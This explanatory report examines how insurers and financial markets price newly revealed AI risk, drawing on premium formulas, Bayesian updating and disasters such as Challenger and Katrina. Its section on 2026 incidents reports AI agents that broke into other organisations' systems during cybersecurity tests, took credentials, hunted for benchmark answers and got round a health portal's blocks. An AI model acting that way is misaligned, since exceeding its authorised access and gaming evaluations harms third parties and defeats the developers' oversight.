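# How insurance and financial markets respond to newly revealed risks from AI systems

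## What an insurance premium and a share price can register about an AI incident

An insurer charges a premium for promising to pay for a loss that may never happen. An investor who buys a company's shares takes on part of whatever the company later earns or has to pay. Both can therefore lose money if they underestimate a danger. A newly revealed risk is a danger that already existed but whose size or mechanism people have only just learned, through an accident, an attack or a disclosure. When such a risk emerges, premiums may rise, insurers may refuse cover, and the shares of exposed firms may fall. Whether this happens with artificial intelligence became a practical question in 2026, when several developers disclosed that their AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' systems.

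Price movements after an AI incident can have different causes, so they don't reliably measure the danger. Insurers and investors may have learned something and revised their estimates (repricing on information). They may have had the evidence for years but treated the risk as roughly zero (neglect), in which case the new price is a late correction. Or a large payout may have depleted insurers' funds (a capital shock), so that premiums rise even though nobody has changed their mind about the risk. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how an insurer sets a premium and what a share price leaves out.

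### Who insures whom

A company that buys insurance will pay somewhat more than the loss costs on average, because it dislikes the gamble, and the insurer can accept the gamble because it holds many of them. *Revised Risk Assessments and the Insurance Industry* (Kousky, 2013) lists the conditions under which insurance works well. Losses should be random, measurable and independent across customers, and enormous losses should be very rare. Customers should not know much more about their own risk than the insurer does, or grow careless once they have cover. There must also be a price that both sides accept. Catastrophe losses tend not to be independent, since one hurricane hits a whole coast, and often no price suits both sides.

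An insurer that holds more of a risk than it can bear buys insurance from a reinsurer, which can spread the risk over more countries and more kinds of disaster. Insurers and reinsurers can also pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose holders earn a high yield but lose money if a defined disaster happens. The market's capacity for a risk is the total cover that insurers are willing to sell for it. When reinsurance becomes scarce or expensive, insurers' customers can end up paying more. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers sharply cut the terrorism cover they sold and charged very high rates for the rest, and Kousky notes that this pushed up what ordinary insurers charged.

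### What goes into a premium

In its simplest form a premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for capital

or P = pL + e + rK, where p is the chance of the loss in a year, L its size, e the cost of running the policy, K the capital that the insurer keeps on hand in case the loss happens, and r the yearly return that the providers of that capital demand.

A hypothetical policy covers a $50m loss that has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is 1% of $50m, or $0.5m. Expenses are $0.1m. The insurer sets aside $20m of capital for the policy (less than $50m, because it does not expect all its customers to claim in the same year) and pays 5% on it, or $1m. The premium is therefore $1.6m.

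That is more than three times the expected loss, and the largest part of it is unrelated to losses in an average year. Rates for catastrophe cover look excessive until a catastrophe happens. Kousky reports that insurers earned 25% on their net worth from homeowners' insurance in Florida from 1993 to 2003, against 2.8% nationwide, but including the hurricane years 2004 and 2005 lowers the Florida average to minus 38.1%.

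Now suppose that the premium on the invented policy goes up to $2.1m after some incident. Here are three ways to get there (figures in millions of dollars):

| What changed | Expected loss | Expenses | Charge for capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% of 20 = 1.0 | 1.6 |
| The insurer now puts the chance of loss at 2% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5% of 20 = 1.0 | 2.1 |
| The insurer now thinks many customers could claim at once, and holds $30m | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% of 30 = 1.5 | 2.1 |
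| A disaster elsewhere has made capital scarce, and it costs 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5% of 20 = 1.5 | 2.1 |

The customer pays the same premium in each case, but in the last one the insurer has learned nothing about the customer's risk. The premium could also reach the same amount because the insurer doesn't know whether the chance of a loss is 0.5% or 5% and adds $0.5m for that uncertainty. This extra charge, beyond what the expected loss requires, is called an ambiguity loading. It matters for AI because insurers have few past claims to work from.

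### Price is only one of the insurer's levers

An insurer that decides a risk is worse than it had thought can raise the premium, lower the limit (the most the policy will pay), attach conditions, or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a named cause of loss from the policy. Kousky finds that companies often make several of these changes at once. In 2002, one airport in the American Midwest saw its liability premium rise by 280% while its insurer also excluded terrorism. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, insurers in many coastal states introduced special hurricane deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer bears before the insurer pays anything), often set at 1% to 5% of the home's value.

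Premiums don't show an insurer's full response to AI risk, because the insurer can also reduce cover. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives the example of a customer with $5m of cyber cover whose policy might pay only $500,000 on a claim involving AI. If the insurer added that cap without changing the premium, the customer lost 90% of their cover for AI claims at the same price. Insurers may also reduce cover when regulators limit premiums. After Florida refused the rates the insurer State Farm wanted, the two sides settled in 2009 on a 14.8% increase, and State Farm dropped 125,000 high-risk policies.

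Many policies don't mention AI. A customer may then have silent AI cover, meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes losses that AI causes, and the parties find out whether those losses are covered when somebody makes a claim. An insurer that clarifies such a policy without changing the premium still changes its exposure, possibly by a lot.

### What a share price leaves out

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price reflects harm to other people only to the extent that investors expect the harm to reduce those profits, through damages, fines, lost customers or the cost of new safeguards. Suppose an AI agent does $100m of damage to third parties, and investors think there is a 10% chance that the developer will have to pay for it. The expected cost to shareholders is $10m. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is 0.001% of its value, which is too small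 to distinguish from ordinary daily movements in the share price.

A share price can also reflect only a limited amount of harm, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A company that causes more harm than its assets and insurance can pay for is judgment-proof, and its victims bear the rest of the loss. Share prices are therefore least informative about the outcomes that worry people most.

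An AI incident can be good news for shareholders. An agent that breaks out of a test environment shows that its developer has poor control over it, but also that it has skills customers will pay for. A flat share price after such an event could mean that investors saw no danger, that they saw one but expected other people to bear it, or that the bad news about control and the good news about skill roughly cancelled out.

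### Losses, revelations and trends

An AI incident can cause a loss, reveal an existing danger, or suggest that the danger is growing. It often does more than one of these, but each warrants a different price.

In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, an AI coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. A realised loss like this need not teach an insurer anything new about the risk. After the heavy tornado losses of 2011, State Farm called catastrophe claims "aberrational" and said it judged them over longer periods than other claims. An insurer that already understands how often tornadoes strike has allowed for some bad years, so one such year doesn't change its estimate of the risk.

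The attacks of 11 September changed insurers' estimate of the risk to the World Trade Center, though the towers had been just as vulnerable the day before. Insurers knew about terrorism, but most had never considered the total loss of the towers, according to interviews that Kousky cites. Their worst case may have been an aircraft destroying a few floors and starting a fire.

Hurricane Katrina, in 2005, was the largest insured loss up to that time. It also showed the modelling firms on which insurers rely that an extreme storm causes kinds of damage they had left out, such as looting and long business closures. And it drew attention to the warming of the seas. RMS, one of those firms, stopped basing its model on the past hundred years of storms and asked scientists what storms to expect as the seas warmed. This change raised modelled losses in Florida by about 40%.

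Insurers have reason to raise a premium once when an incident reveals a risk that already existed, but repeatedly when the risk itself is growing. A growing risk also makes old claims a poor guide to future losses. The risk from AI is probably growing. In a statement about a break-in by its own models, OpenAI (2026) cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which recent models were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. Claims from 2025 would then understate the risk in 2027, even if every insurer had interpreted them correctly.

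An incident can change an insurer's estimate of how often claims will occur (frequency) or how large they will be (severity), and either change moves the expected loss. Trade journalists were the first to raise the effect on frequency, and Snape (2026) reported on it in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* within days of OpenAI's statement. The loss of both towers changed the estimate of severity.

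The estimate of correlation, the tendency of losses to occur together, affects the premium through the capital charge instead and can matter more. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $50m in a year, so that it pays out $50m a year on average. If the losses are independent, $200m is enough to pay every claim in all but about 0.3% of years, which satisfies the European Union's rule that an insurer's yearly chance of insolvency should not exceed 0.5%. If all 100 customers depend on the same AI model and fail together, the average payout is still $50m a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $5 billion and would need to hold that full amount to satisfy the rule. The capital behind each policy rises from $2m to $50m. *Agentic AI and the law*, by Artzt and deVadoss, makes the same point about attacks that a machine can repeat with little effort against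 thousands of targets that share a known weakness. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can absorb a single $400m loss, but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

Finally, legal liability determines who has to pay. A court ruling could multiply the expected cost to a developer's insurer overnight, even if no agent behaved differently. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains why the question of who pays is still open. A developer's insurance for professional errors will generally pay out only if the developer did something wrong, and when the agent acted on its own, the claimant has to establish what that was.

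### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and was still checking whether it had lost any customer data. On 21 July OpenAI said that the intruder was its own models, which had gone looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark it was testing them on. It later said that they had also used four accounts on other services.

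OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, the models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

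A case involving Meta's Muse model followed on 5 August, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, by guessing a password in one case and using login details from public records in the other two. Google said the model stopped by itself each time, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google had told the companies but not the public, which learned of the incidents through the Wall Street Journal.

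The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all arose in tests run by one contractor, Irregular, whose spokesperson said that Google's problem was the same one that had affected other developers. An underwriter who counted them as three independent failures would overestimate how often such failures happen and underestimate how correlated they are.

On 24 September the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent was researching medical spending on 18 June when it got round the portal's blocks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September and that the prime minister criticised the delay. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence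 that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

More cases surfaced after that, usually months after they happened. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists apparently failed attempts on a Canadian government website in May and June. Researchers reported these on 28 September and would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that an independent researcher had already found that OpenAI agents were probing Hugging Face on 13 May, two months before the break-in. Any count of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and markets could not have responded to most of them when they happened.

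Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from late August, states that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents "did not cause reported damage". This slightly understates the losses. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised and brought in outside forensic specialists, and the same report lists forensic work and system recovery among the costs that cyber policies cover. Nobody has published what this work cost, and accounts of the incidents barely mention business interruption, commonly the largest part of a cyber claim. No insurance claim arising from the incidents has become public. There may be small ones, since customers and insurers seldom announce them, and some costs may have fallen below a deductible.

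For insurers, these were mostly near misses, events that show a danger without causing the loss they could have caused. Share prices could register little either, because OpenAI and Hugging Face were privately held that summer, the Medicare portal belongs to a government, and Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November, according to KTVU. Without large claims, the incidents themselves cannot have drained insurers' funds, which rules out one explanation for any later rise in the price of AI cover. Losses elsewhere could still drain those funds and raise the price. Kousky notes, for example, that earthquake cover became more expensive after Hurricane Katrina.

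## The view that markets learn from what an incident reveals

On this view, an insurer that charged little for a risk before an incident and much more afterwards may have been right both times. The right price depends on the evidence available, and the incident provided evidence that the underwriter could not have had earlier. If the view is correct, prices should change even after an incident that caused no damage. They should change most for the risks people knew least about and for the firms most like the one involved.

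### How far one event should move an estimate

Suppose an insurer wants to know how often a certain kind of loss happens. It can describe its beliefs with a Gamma distribution, a curve over possible yearly rates that depends on just two numbers, a count of events a and a number of years b. The insurer is then as confident as if it had watched for b years and seen a events, and its best estimate of the rate is a/b. If it watches for another t years and sees n events, and if events arrive at random at a steady rate, Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

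new estimate = (a + n) / (b + t)

For a risk that the insurer knows very little about, a could be 0.5 and b could be 50, since a weak hunch drawn from loosely similar risks might carry about as much weight as half an event in 50 years of records. The estimate is 0.5/50, or 1% a year, and one event in the next year raises it to 1.5/51, or about 2.9%. If the insurer instead has a record of 50 events in 5,000 years, which it could build up by following 500 similar warehouses for ten years, the estimate is again 1%, but one event in the next year raises it only to 51/5,001, or about 1.02%.

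| Record behind the estimate | Estimate now | After a year with no event | After a year with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 events in 50 years | 1.00% | 0.98% | 2.94% |
| 50 events in 5,000 years | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.02% |

With the thin record, there is about a one in twelve chance that the true rate is above 3%. With the long record, that chance is practically zero, so a single event would barely change the insurer's estimate. For the hypothetical $50m policy described earlier, one event would raise the premium from $1.6m to about $2.6m if the insurer had only the thin record, even if expenses and capital stayed the same. With the long record, the premium would rise by about $10,000.

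Such a jump does not by itself show that the original price was too low. Suppose the insurer covers 100 unrelated risks and has only the thin record for each. In a typical year about one of them produces an event, and the insurer raises its estimate for that risk to 2.94%. The other 99 have no events, so it lowers its estimate for each to 0.98%. The average across all 100 is still 1%, as the insurer had assumed. The insurer appears to have badly underpriced the risk that produced an event because only that risk makes the news.

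An incident should move the price of a risk most when the risk is poorly known, as the risks from AI are. If an underwriter starts from the thin record and counts the break-ins during tests of Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models as three events in one year, the estimate rises to 3.5/51, or 6.9%. If the underwriter counts them as a single fault at the contractor the three companies shared, the estimate is 2.9%.

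The formula also implies that the higher price should last. The estimate is still about 2.5% after ten quiet years and takes 99 quiet years to return to 1%. If a premium falls back within a few years, this kind of learning can't explain the original increase unless the risk itself has shrunk.

### Which events change insurers' estimates

Kousky describes three situations in which an extreme event can make an insurer revise its estimate. The insurer may have too little data to know how losses are distributed, as with the thin record above. The event may be a sign that the distribution is changing. Or it may expose a risk the insurer had left out of its calculations. These situations can overlap. Terrorism fits all three because data are scarce, attackers change their targets, and new kinds of attack appear.

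Selling cheap terrorism cover for American buildings was more reasonable before 2001 than it looks now. Insurers had absorbed the losses from the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center without much trouble, and only 0.5% of terrorist actions between 1991 and 1998 took place in North America. Insurers then learned from the attacks of 11 September that terrorism losses could be correlated as well as severe. One event produced claims under property, business interruption, liability, workers' compensation, aviation, life and health policies. Insurers also realised that an event of this size could reduce the value of their investments just when they needed the money to pay claims.

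An incident can reveal specific errors in insurers' estimates, as the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California did. Insurers had collected $3.4 billion in earthquake premiums over the previous 25 years and paid out $15 billion. Analysts who reviewed the claims found that many owners had underinsured their homes, and that outbuildings were more fragile and made up more of a property's value than insurers had assumed. They also found large differences between buildings that did not show up in data by postal code. An insurer that can identify such errors in its old estimate has a stronger claim to have learned something than one that cites only the size of the loss.

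Kousky concludes that insurers learn in jumps, because they often don't see how a risk has been changing until an extreme event occurs. But she warns that they may give too much weight to a recent event, or overreact under pressure from investors. She found very little research that separates revised estimates of risk from the other reasons premiums rise after a disaster.

### Learning that the old evidence is worth less

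Insurers can also revise a price without any new event, if they realise their records are less informative than they had thought. Moore (2024), in *Learning, Catastrophic Risk and Ambiguity in the Climate Change Era*, simulated this for floods in New York City. She took the heaviest daily rainfall of each year from 1994 to 2023 at the Central Park gauge and used federal flood insurance claims to estimate how damage rises with rainfall. It rises so steeply that the quarter of years with the heaviest downpours accounts for 65% of losses, and the quarter with the lightest for 5%.

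Moore compares two ways for an insurer to interpret the same 30 years of rainfall. The insurer can assume that the pattern stayed the same throughout, or it can allow for a steady trend, initially treating an upward trend as just as likely as a downward one. Either way, it applies Bayes' rule and knows exactly how much damage a given rainfall causes. Allowing for a trend raises its expected losses by 32% without any additional storm, and raises the premium by the same percentage if it charges the expected loss.

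The estimate goes up even though the trend could run in either direction, because one or two very wet years are enough to rule out a steep decline, while a steep increase is harder to rule out. Extreme rain is rare, and 30 years might contain little of it by luck. This leaves more ways for the risk to be worse than the insurer had assumed than better, and damage rises so steeply that the bad possibilities dominate the average. The median loss goes up by only 17%, but the once-in-200-years loss goes up by 61%. Moore found the same pattern in an artificial record with no trend, so the New York weather did not cause it.

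The variance of losses, which measures how widely they swing from year to year, nearly triples. Spreading the same amount of cover across ten independent markets doesn't remove this difference, because the doubt about the climate applies to all of them. In a hypothetical catastrophe bond, the yield that investors require above a safe return rises from 5.6% to 8.0%. The insurer also reacts more strongly to news. If the last year of the record had been extreme, expected losses would have been 8% higher for an insurer that assumes a steady climate, but 20% higher for one that allows for a trend. An underwriter of AI risks has even more reason to react strongly, because the record is much shorter and a new generation of models arrives every few months.

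The 32% increase in Moore's working paper is best taken as an illustration of a mechanism. The paper doesn't measure what any insurer did, and Moore chose the range of possible trends arbitrarily. A wider range would probably have produced a larger increase. Other assumptions make the increase smaller, because the insurer in her model already knows how much damage each rainfall causes and the shape of the tail (how quickly the chance of ever more extreme rain declines).

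### House prices in a county that the hurricane missed

In real markets, people usually learn something from a disaster at the same time as it destroys things. House prices where Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992 could have fallen because of the damage, because people moved away, or because buyers feared storms more. In *Market responses to hurricanes*, Hallstrom and Smith (2005) tried to isolate the effect of fear by studying Lee County, which Andrew missed. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the price of homes in the areas most exposed to storms with the change for less exposed homes over the same period. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out. The exposed homes lost about 19% of their value.

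Most of the AI incidents of 2026 were near misses too, so this study is probably the closest precedent for them. The people of Lee County had suffered no damage, but buyers still paid less for homes there. It is less clear what the buyers had learned. At a 5% interest rate, a permanent 19% fall in price is equivalent to an extra cost of just under 1% of the home's original value every year. Buyers may have expected that much more storm damage each year, or they may have expected a smaller increase but wanted a further discount for the worry.

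They may also have expected to pay more for insurance. Someone who had learned nothing about hurricanes would still offer less for a house that had become more expensive to insure. The design removes the effect of premium increases that were equal for all homes, but not of increases that were larger in the exposed areas. According to Kousky, Florida's regulators let insurers raise premiums only gradually in the decade after Andrew, so insurance costs are less likely to explain the whole 19%. They still could, since buyers could anticipate the later increases.

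### Utility shares after Three Mile Island

Share prices allow a different test, because an accident at one company can reveal something about others that had no accident. Researchers usually run an event study, which tests whether a share moved more on some news than would be expected from the market's movement. Suppose a share normally falls by 0.5% when the market falls by 1%. If the market falls by 2%, the share would be expected to fall by 1%. If it falls by 5% instead, its "abnormal return" is minus 4%.

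On 28 March 1979 a reactor failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the first such accident in the United States. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) examined how the accident affected the shares of electric utilities. Aktar (2005) gives the main results in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents*. Five weeks after the accident, shares in the 83 utilities studied had lost 4% on average. The average loss was 6.6% for utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity and 6.9% for those with reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, which had also built the one at Three Mile Island.

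This ordering fits the learning view well, because indiscriminate panic about electricity companies would have hit utilities that burned coal just as hard. Aktar's own analysis of Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster found that utilities with reactors close to large populations lost more, as we would expect if investors were considering the damage an accident could do. Bond investors made a similar distinction. Aktar reports that Barrett, Heuson and Kolb found that the extra yield on the bonds of all electric utilities rose after Three Mile Island, but much more for those with nuclear plants.

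Investors may have been learning how the government would respond to the accident rather than how dangerous reactors were. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the cause of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. State and local commissions also became more likely to stop utilities from recovering their operating costs. An investor who thought reactors were as safe as before would still have had good reason to sell. The fall in share prices would then reflect new information about profits, not about the danger. The same ambiguity would arise if an AI developer's shares fell after an incident that made new rules more likely.

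Researchers also dispute whether the accident caused a distinct fall at all. An event study needs a stable baseline, and the accident may have changed how strongly utility shares moved with the rest of the market. *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident* reports negative abnormal returns under the usual method, but none after adjusting for such a change and for correlation between one day's returns and the next. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* raises a similar objection to the results of Bowen and colleagues. If the critics are right, the figures of 6.6% and 6.9% are much less reliable than they appear. Investors may still have learned something, because a lasting change in how a share moves with the market is itself a response to the accident. Bowen and colleagues also found that utility shares had become riskier, particularly those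 of companies with more nuclear capacity.

### The Challenger crash

The most famous case for the learning view is the stock market's reaction on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded, 28 January 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed the trading that followed minute by minute. The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. By 11:52 so many investors wanted to sell Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its shares. Shares in the other three main contractors continued to trade, falling by between 5% and 9% at their lowest points before recovering much of the loss.

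| Contractor | Part in the shuttle programme | Share of sales from NASA | Share price over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | −11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell International | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | −2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | −2.1% |

In June a presidential commission concluded that seals in Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold. Analysts at several brokerages had meanwhile called the fall in Thiokol's shares an overreaction. Maloney and Mulherin add up what the accident eventually cost the company: $7m in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10m forfeited to NASA, about $40m in lost profit on repair work, and $150m in lost profit on a contract for which it decided not to bid. The total of $207m is close to the $200m in value that Thiokol's shares lost on the day of the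 accident. That total is uncertain, though, because most of it is an assumed 10% profit on a contract that Thiokol might not have won.

*Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a separate study of the crash, supports this result. It found that investors had identified Thiokol within days as the company most likely to suffer, and that any wider effect was limited to contractors that received more than 5% of their revenue from NASA.

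*Crowds and market caps* (John Q, 2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, suggested that investors may have singled out Thiokol without knowing that its rockets were at fault. The shuttle programme was going to stop for a long time whatever the cause, and this would hurt a rocket specialist more than three large diversified companies. The journalist James Surowiecki, who had used the case in his book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, replied that Thiokol also made salt, chemicals and airbags. Maloney and Mulherin answer more precisely that Thiokol depended on NASA for roughly twice as much of its sales as the others did, so a delay alone should have lowered its share price by about 4.5%, not 12%. This is some evidence that investors suspected the rockets, although a company's share of sales to NASA is only a rough guide to how much of its profit came from the shuttle.

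Maloney and Mulherin also could not establish how the information got into Thiokol's share price. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA had worried about the seals for at least a year, and some at Thiokol had advised against launching that morning. The researchers found no reported sales by company insiders that day, though junior engineers did not have to report their trades. Everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided a combined loss of only about $114,000. One commenter on John Q's post thought traders needed no inside knowledge, because the big rockets were the obvious thing to blame for a fiery explosion.

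A second shuttle disaster lends some support to that suggestion. Columbia broke up in February 2003. On the next trading day Alliant Techsystems, which by then owned the booster business, fell by 11.7%, according to *Shuttle disaster affects aerospace stocks* (2003). Attention soon turned to insulating foam from the external fuel tank, which Lockheed Martin made. Lockheed's shares fell by only about 3%, according to an analysis that another commenter quoted under John Q's post. The booster maker's shares thus fell by almost the same percentage after Columbia as after Challenger, although the boosters had caused only the Challenger disaster. Investors may have been pricing the company's dependence on the shuttle programme both times, or they may have remembered 1986 and assumed the boosters were at fault again. An investment bank also downgraded Alliant that day, but because of the accident's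 likely consequences, so the downgrade hardly counts as a separate cause.

### Lucky guesses and selected cases

Challenger became a famous example because investors turned out to be right. With four contractors, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, so anyone who looks through enough disasters will find some in which investors singled out the right company by chance. Journals may add to the problem if they favor studies that find a clear price reaction over those that find none.

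Studying a whole class of accidents leaves less room for this kind of selection. Maloney and Mulherin cite earlier research by Mitchell and Maloney on airline crashes, in which investors also seemed good at detecting fault. Some published results do not fit the learning view. Kalra, Henderson and Raines found that Chernobyl had the largest effect on American utilities that got less than 20% of their power from nuclear plants, not on those that depended on it more. Aktar calls this an anomaly. The result is also hard to explain because Soviet reactors had a different design, so the accident should have revealed less about American ones. A fair test for AI would have to include every incident of a given kind, including those after which no price moved.

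Another difficulty is that investors may learn from an incident what they could have learned earlier. Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading in Thiokol's shares around earlier launches, so the problem with the seals was probably new to most investors in January 1986, though the engineers already knew about it. Three months before the fatal crash, the company had asked for help with the seals at a conference of automotive engineers. An investor who looked into that request could have started learning about the problem then.

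## The view that markets ignore a disaster until it strikes and then forget it

A second view of how markets respond to disasters is that most repricing corrects an oversight. An investor who sold Thiokol's shares only after the shuttle crash, for example, was correcting an oversight if they could have found out about the shuttle's seals in the autumn of 1985. People treat small probabilities as zero, and companies that charge for a danger lose customers to companies that don't. A disaster frightens both buyers and sellers, but their worry fades over the following years, even if the danger is as great as before.

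On the learning view, there should have been little evidence of the danger before the disaster, and the higher price should last. If markets instead ignore a danger until it strikes and then forget it, that evidence should already have been available, and the price increase should fade faster than the record justifies.

### Dangers too unlikely to think about

*Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001) describes a laboratory experiment in which people could bid for insurance against an unlikely loss. Many bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss. Those who bid nothing seem to have rounded the probability down to zero.

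Kunreuther and Pauly explain this with a threshold model. People first judge whether an event is likely enough to worry about. If they decide it isn't, they don't consider how large the loss would be, so they ignore insurance even if the loss would be ruinous or the insurance cheap. After a disaster they can easily picture another one, and people tend to judge events that come readily to mind as more probable (the availability heuristic). The perceived probability now exceeds the threshold, so they consider buying insurance. A modest change in belief can therefore take someone from no interest in insurance to buying a full policy.

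People also find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. In another experiment, participants judged a fictitious chemical plant to be about equally safe whether the chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, though the expected loss is a hundred times larger in the first case.

Kunreuther had reached a similar conclusion from a survey, published in 1978, of homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes. Most were reluctant to insure because they believed a disaster would not happen to them, according to the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997). Laboratory studies from the same period found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against rare large ones, although under economic theory they should do the opposite. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*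 (1977) gives two explanations: the threshold, and a preference for gambling on a large loss over accepting a small certain one.

Companies may make the same mistake. In BRINK's interview *Which Biases Are Impacting Your Decision Making*, Kunreuther said that the firms he had studied most often went wrong by believing a risk was below their threshold of concern. But those firms were describing disasters they had been through, so we can't tell from his interviews with them how many firms ignored a risk and never suffered for it.

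### Why competition may not punish the careless

Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, explain why professionals who misjudge risks may not lose money and leave the market. They use the term "disaster myopia" for a systematic tendency to underestimate the chance of rare events with very large effects. People judge such an event to be less likely the longer ago it last happened, and after enough quiet years they treat the chance as zero. Their companies take on more of the risk and become less able to withstand it. A company that still charges for the risk then has to compete with others that don't.

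The hypothetical $50m policy described earlier had a 1% yearly chance of loss and a premium of $1.6m. A rival insurer that puts the chance of loss at zero would expect no losses and see no need to hold capital, so a premium of $0.1m would cover its costs. The rival has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim, and by then the careful insurer may have no customers left.

Guttentag and Herring's main example is bank lending to foreign countries in the 1970s. The last wave of national defaults had been four decades earlier, and foreign loans seemed safer than domestic ones. Citibank's losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans and 0.70% of its domestic loans. From 1973 to 1980, an average of 66 financial institutions a year entered the market for the first time, and 70% of banks in a survey named aggressive pricing by newcomers as a very important pressure on interest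 margins. The economist Edwards used these margins to estimate how likely lenders thought default was. Between 1976 and 1980 the estimate fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, though Guttentag and Herring think the true chance was probably rising.

When the debt crisis broke out in August 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their shareholders' equity to five countries that were struggling to pay. Anyone who judged the danger by interest margins in the years before the crisis would have concluded that it was shrinking.

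Bankers also had reasons to ignore the danger even if they judged it correctly. Their pay depended on the current year's lending, and they might have moved to another bank by the time a borrower defaulted. They could hope for a government rescue, particularly if all the other banks were in the same position. They also made short-term loans, which they thought would let them withdraw their money before a default. One bank might have managed this, but a country in trouble can't repay all its lenders at once. Insurers may take similar comfort from one-year policies because they can exclude a risk at the next renewal, but this doesn't protect them from losses in the first disaster.

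A banker who saw the danger but expected somebody else to pay for it would have made the same loans as one who didn't see it. Guttentag and Herring accept that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a crisis, because the true probability remains unknown. They suggest looking for symptoms instead. If a company has collected no information about its exposure, it probably hasn't thought about the risk. Banks in the 1970s routinely lent to countries without adequate data on how much those countries already owed. An insurer that has never asked which of its customers use AI agents would have the same symptom.

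### How mildly bad news can cause a crash

Forgetting a possible outcome may be more dangerous than underestimating it. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, model a market in which nobody considers the worst case. They had in mind the American mortgage market before 2007, where investors wanted more safe bonds than existed and banks made apparently safe ones out of mortgages.

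In the model, people consider only the two most likely outcomes. Suppose a bank owns a bundle of loans that will pay $120 if the economy grows, $80 in a downturn and $50 in a recession. The probabilities here are invented:

| Outcome | The loans pay | True chance at first | Chance people assume at first | True chance after bad news | Chance people assume after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
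| Growth | $120 | 80.0% | 87.9% | 76.4% | 86.4% |
| Downturn | $80 | 11.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Recession | $50 | 9.0% | 0% | 12.0% | 13.6% |

At first nobody considers a recession, so everyone believes the loans will pay at least $80. The bank sells $80 of claims that it and its customers regard as perfectly safe. If they had considered a recession, the bank could have sold only $50 of such claims.

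Then some mildly bad news raises the true chance of a recession from 9% to 12%. A recession is now slightly more likely than a downturn, so people start thinking about the recession instead. They realise that in the worst case they would get back only 62.5 cents for each dollar promised. They had bought the claims for safety, so they all try to sell. If the banks can't afford to buy the claims back, the price falls to 62.5% of that of a genuinely safe bond.

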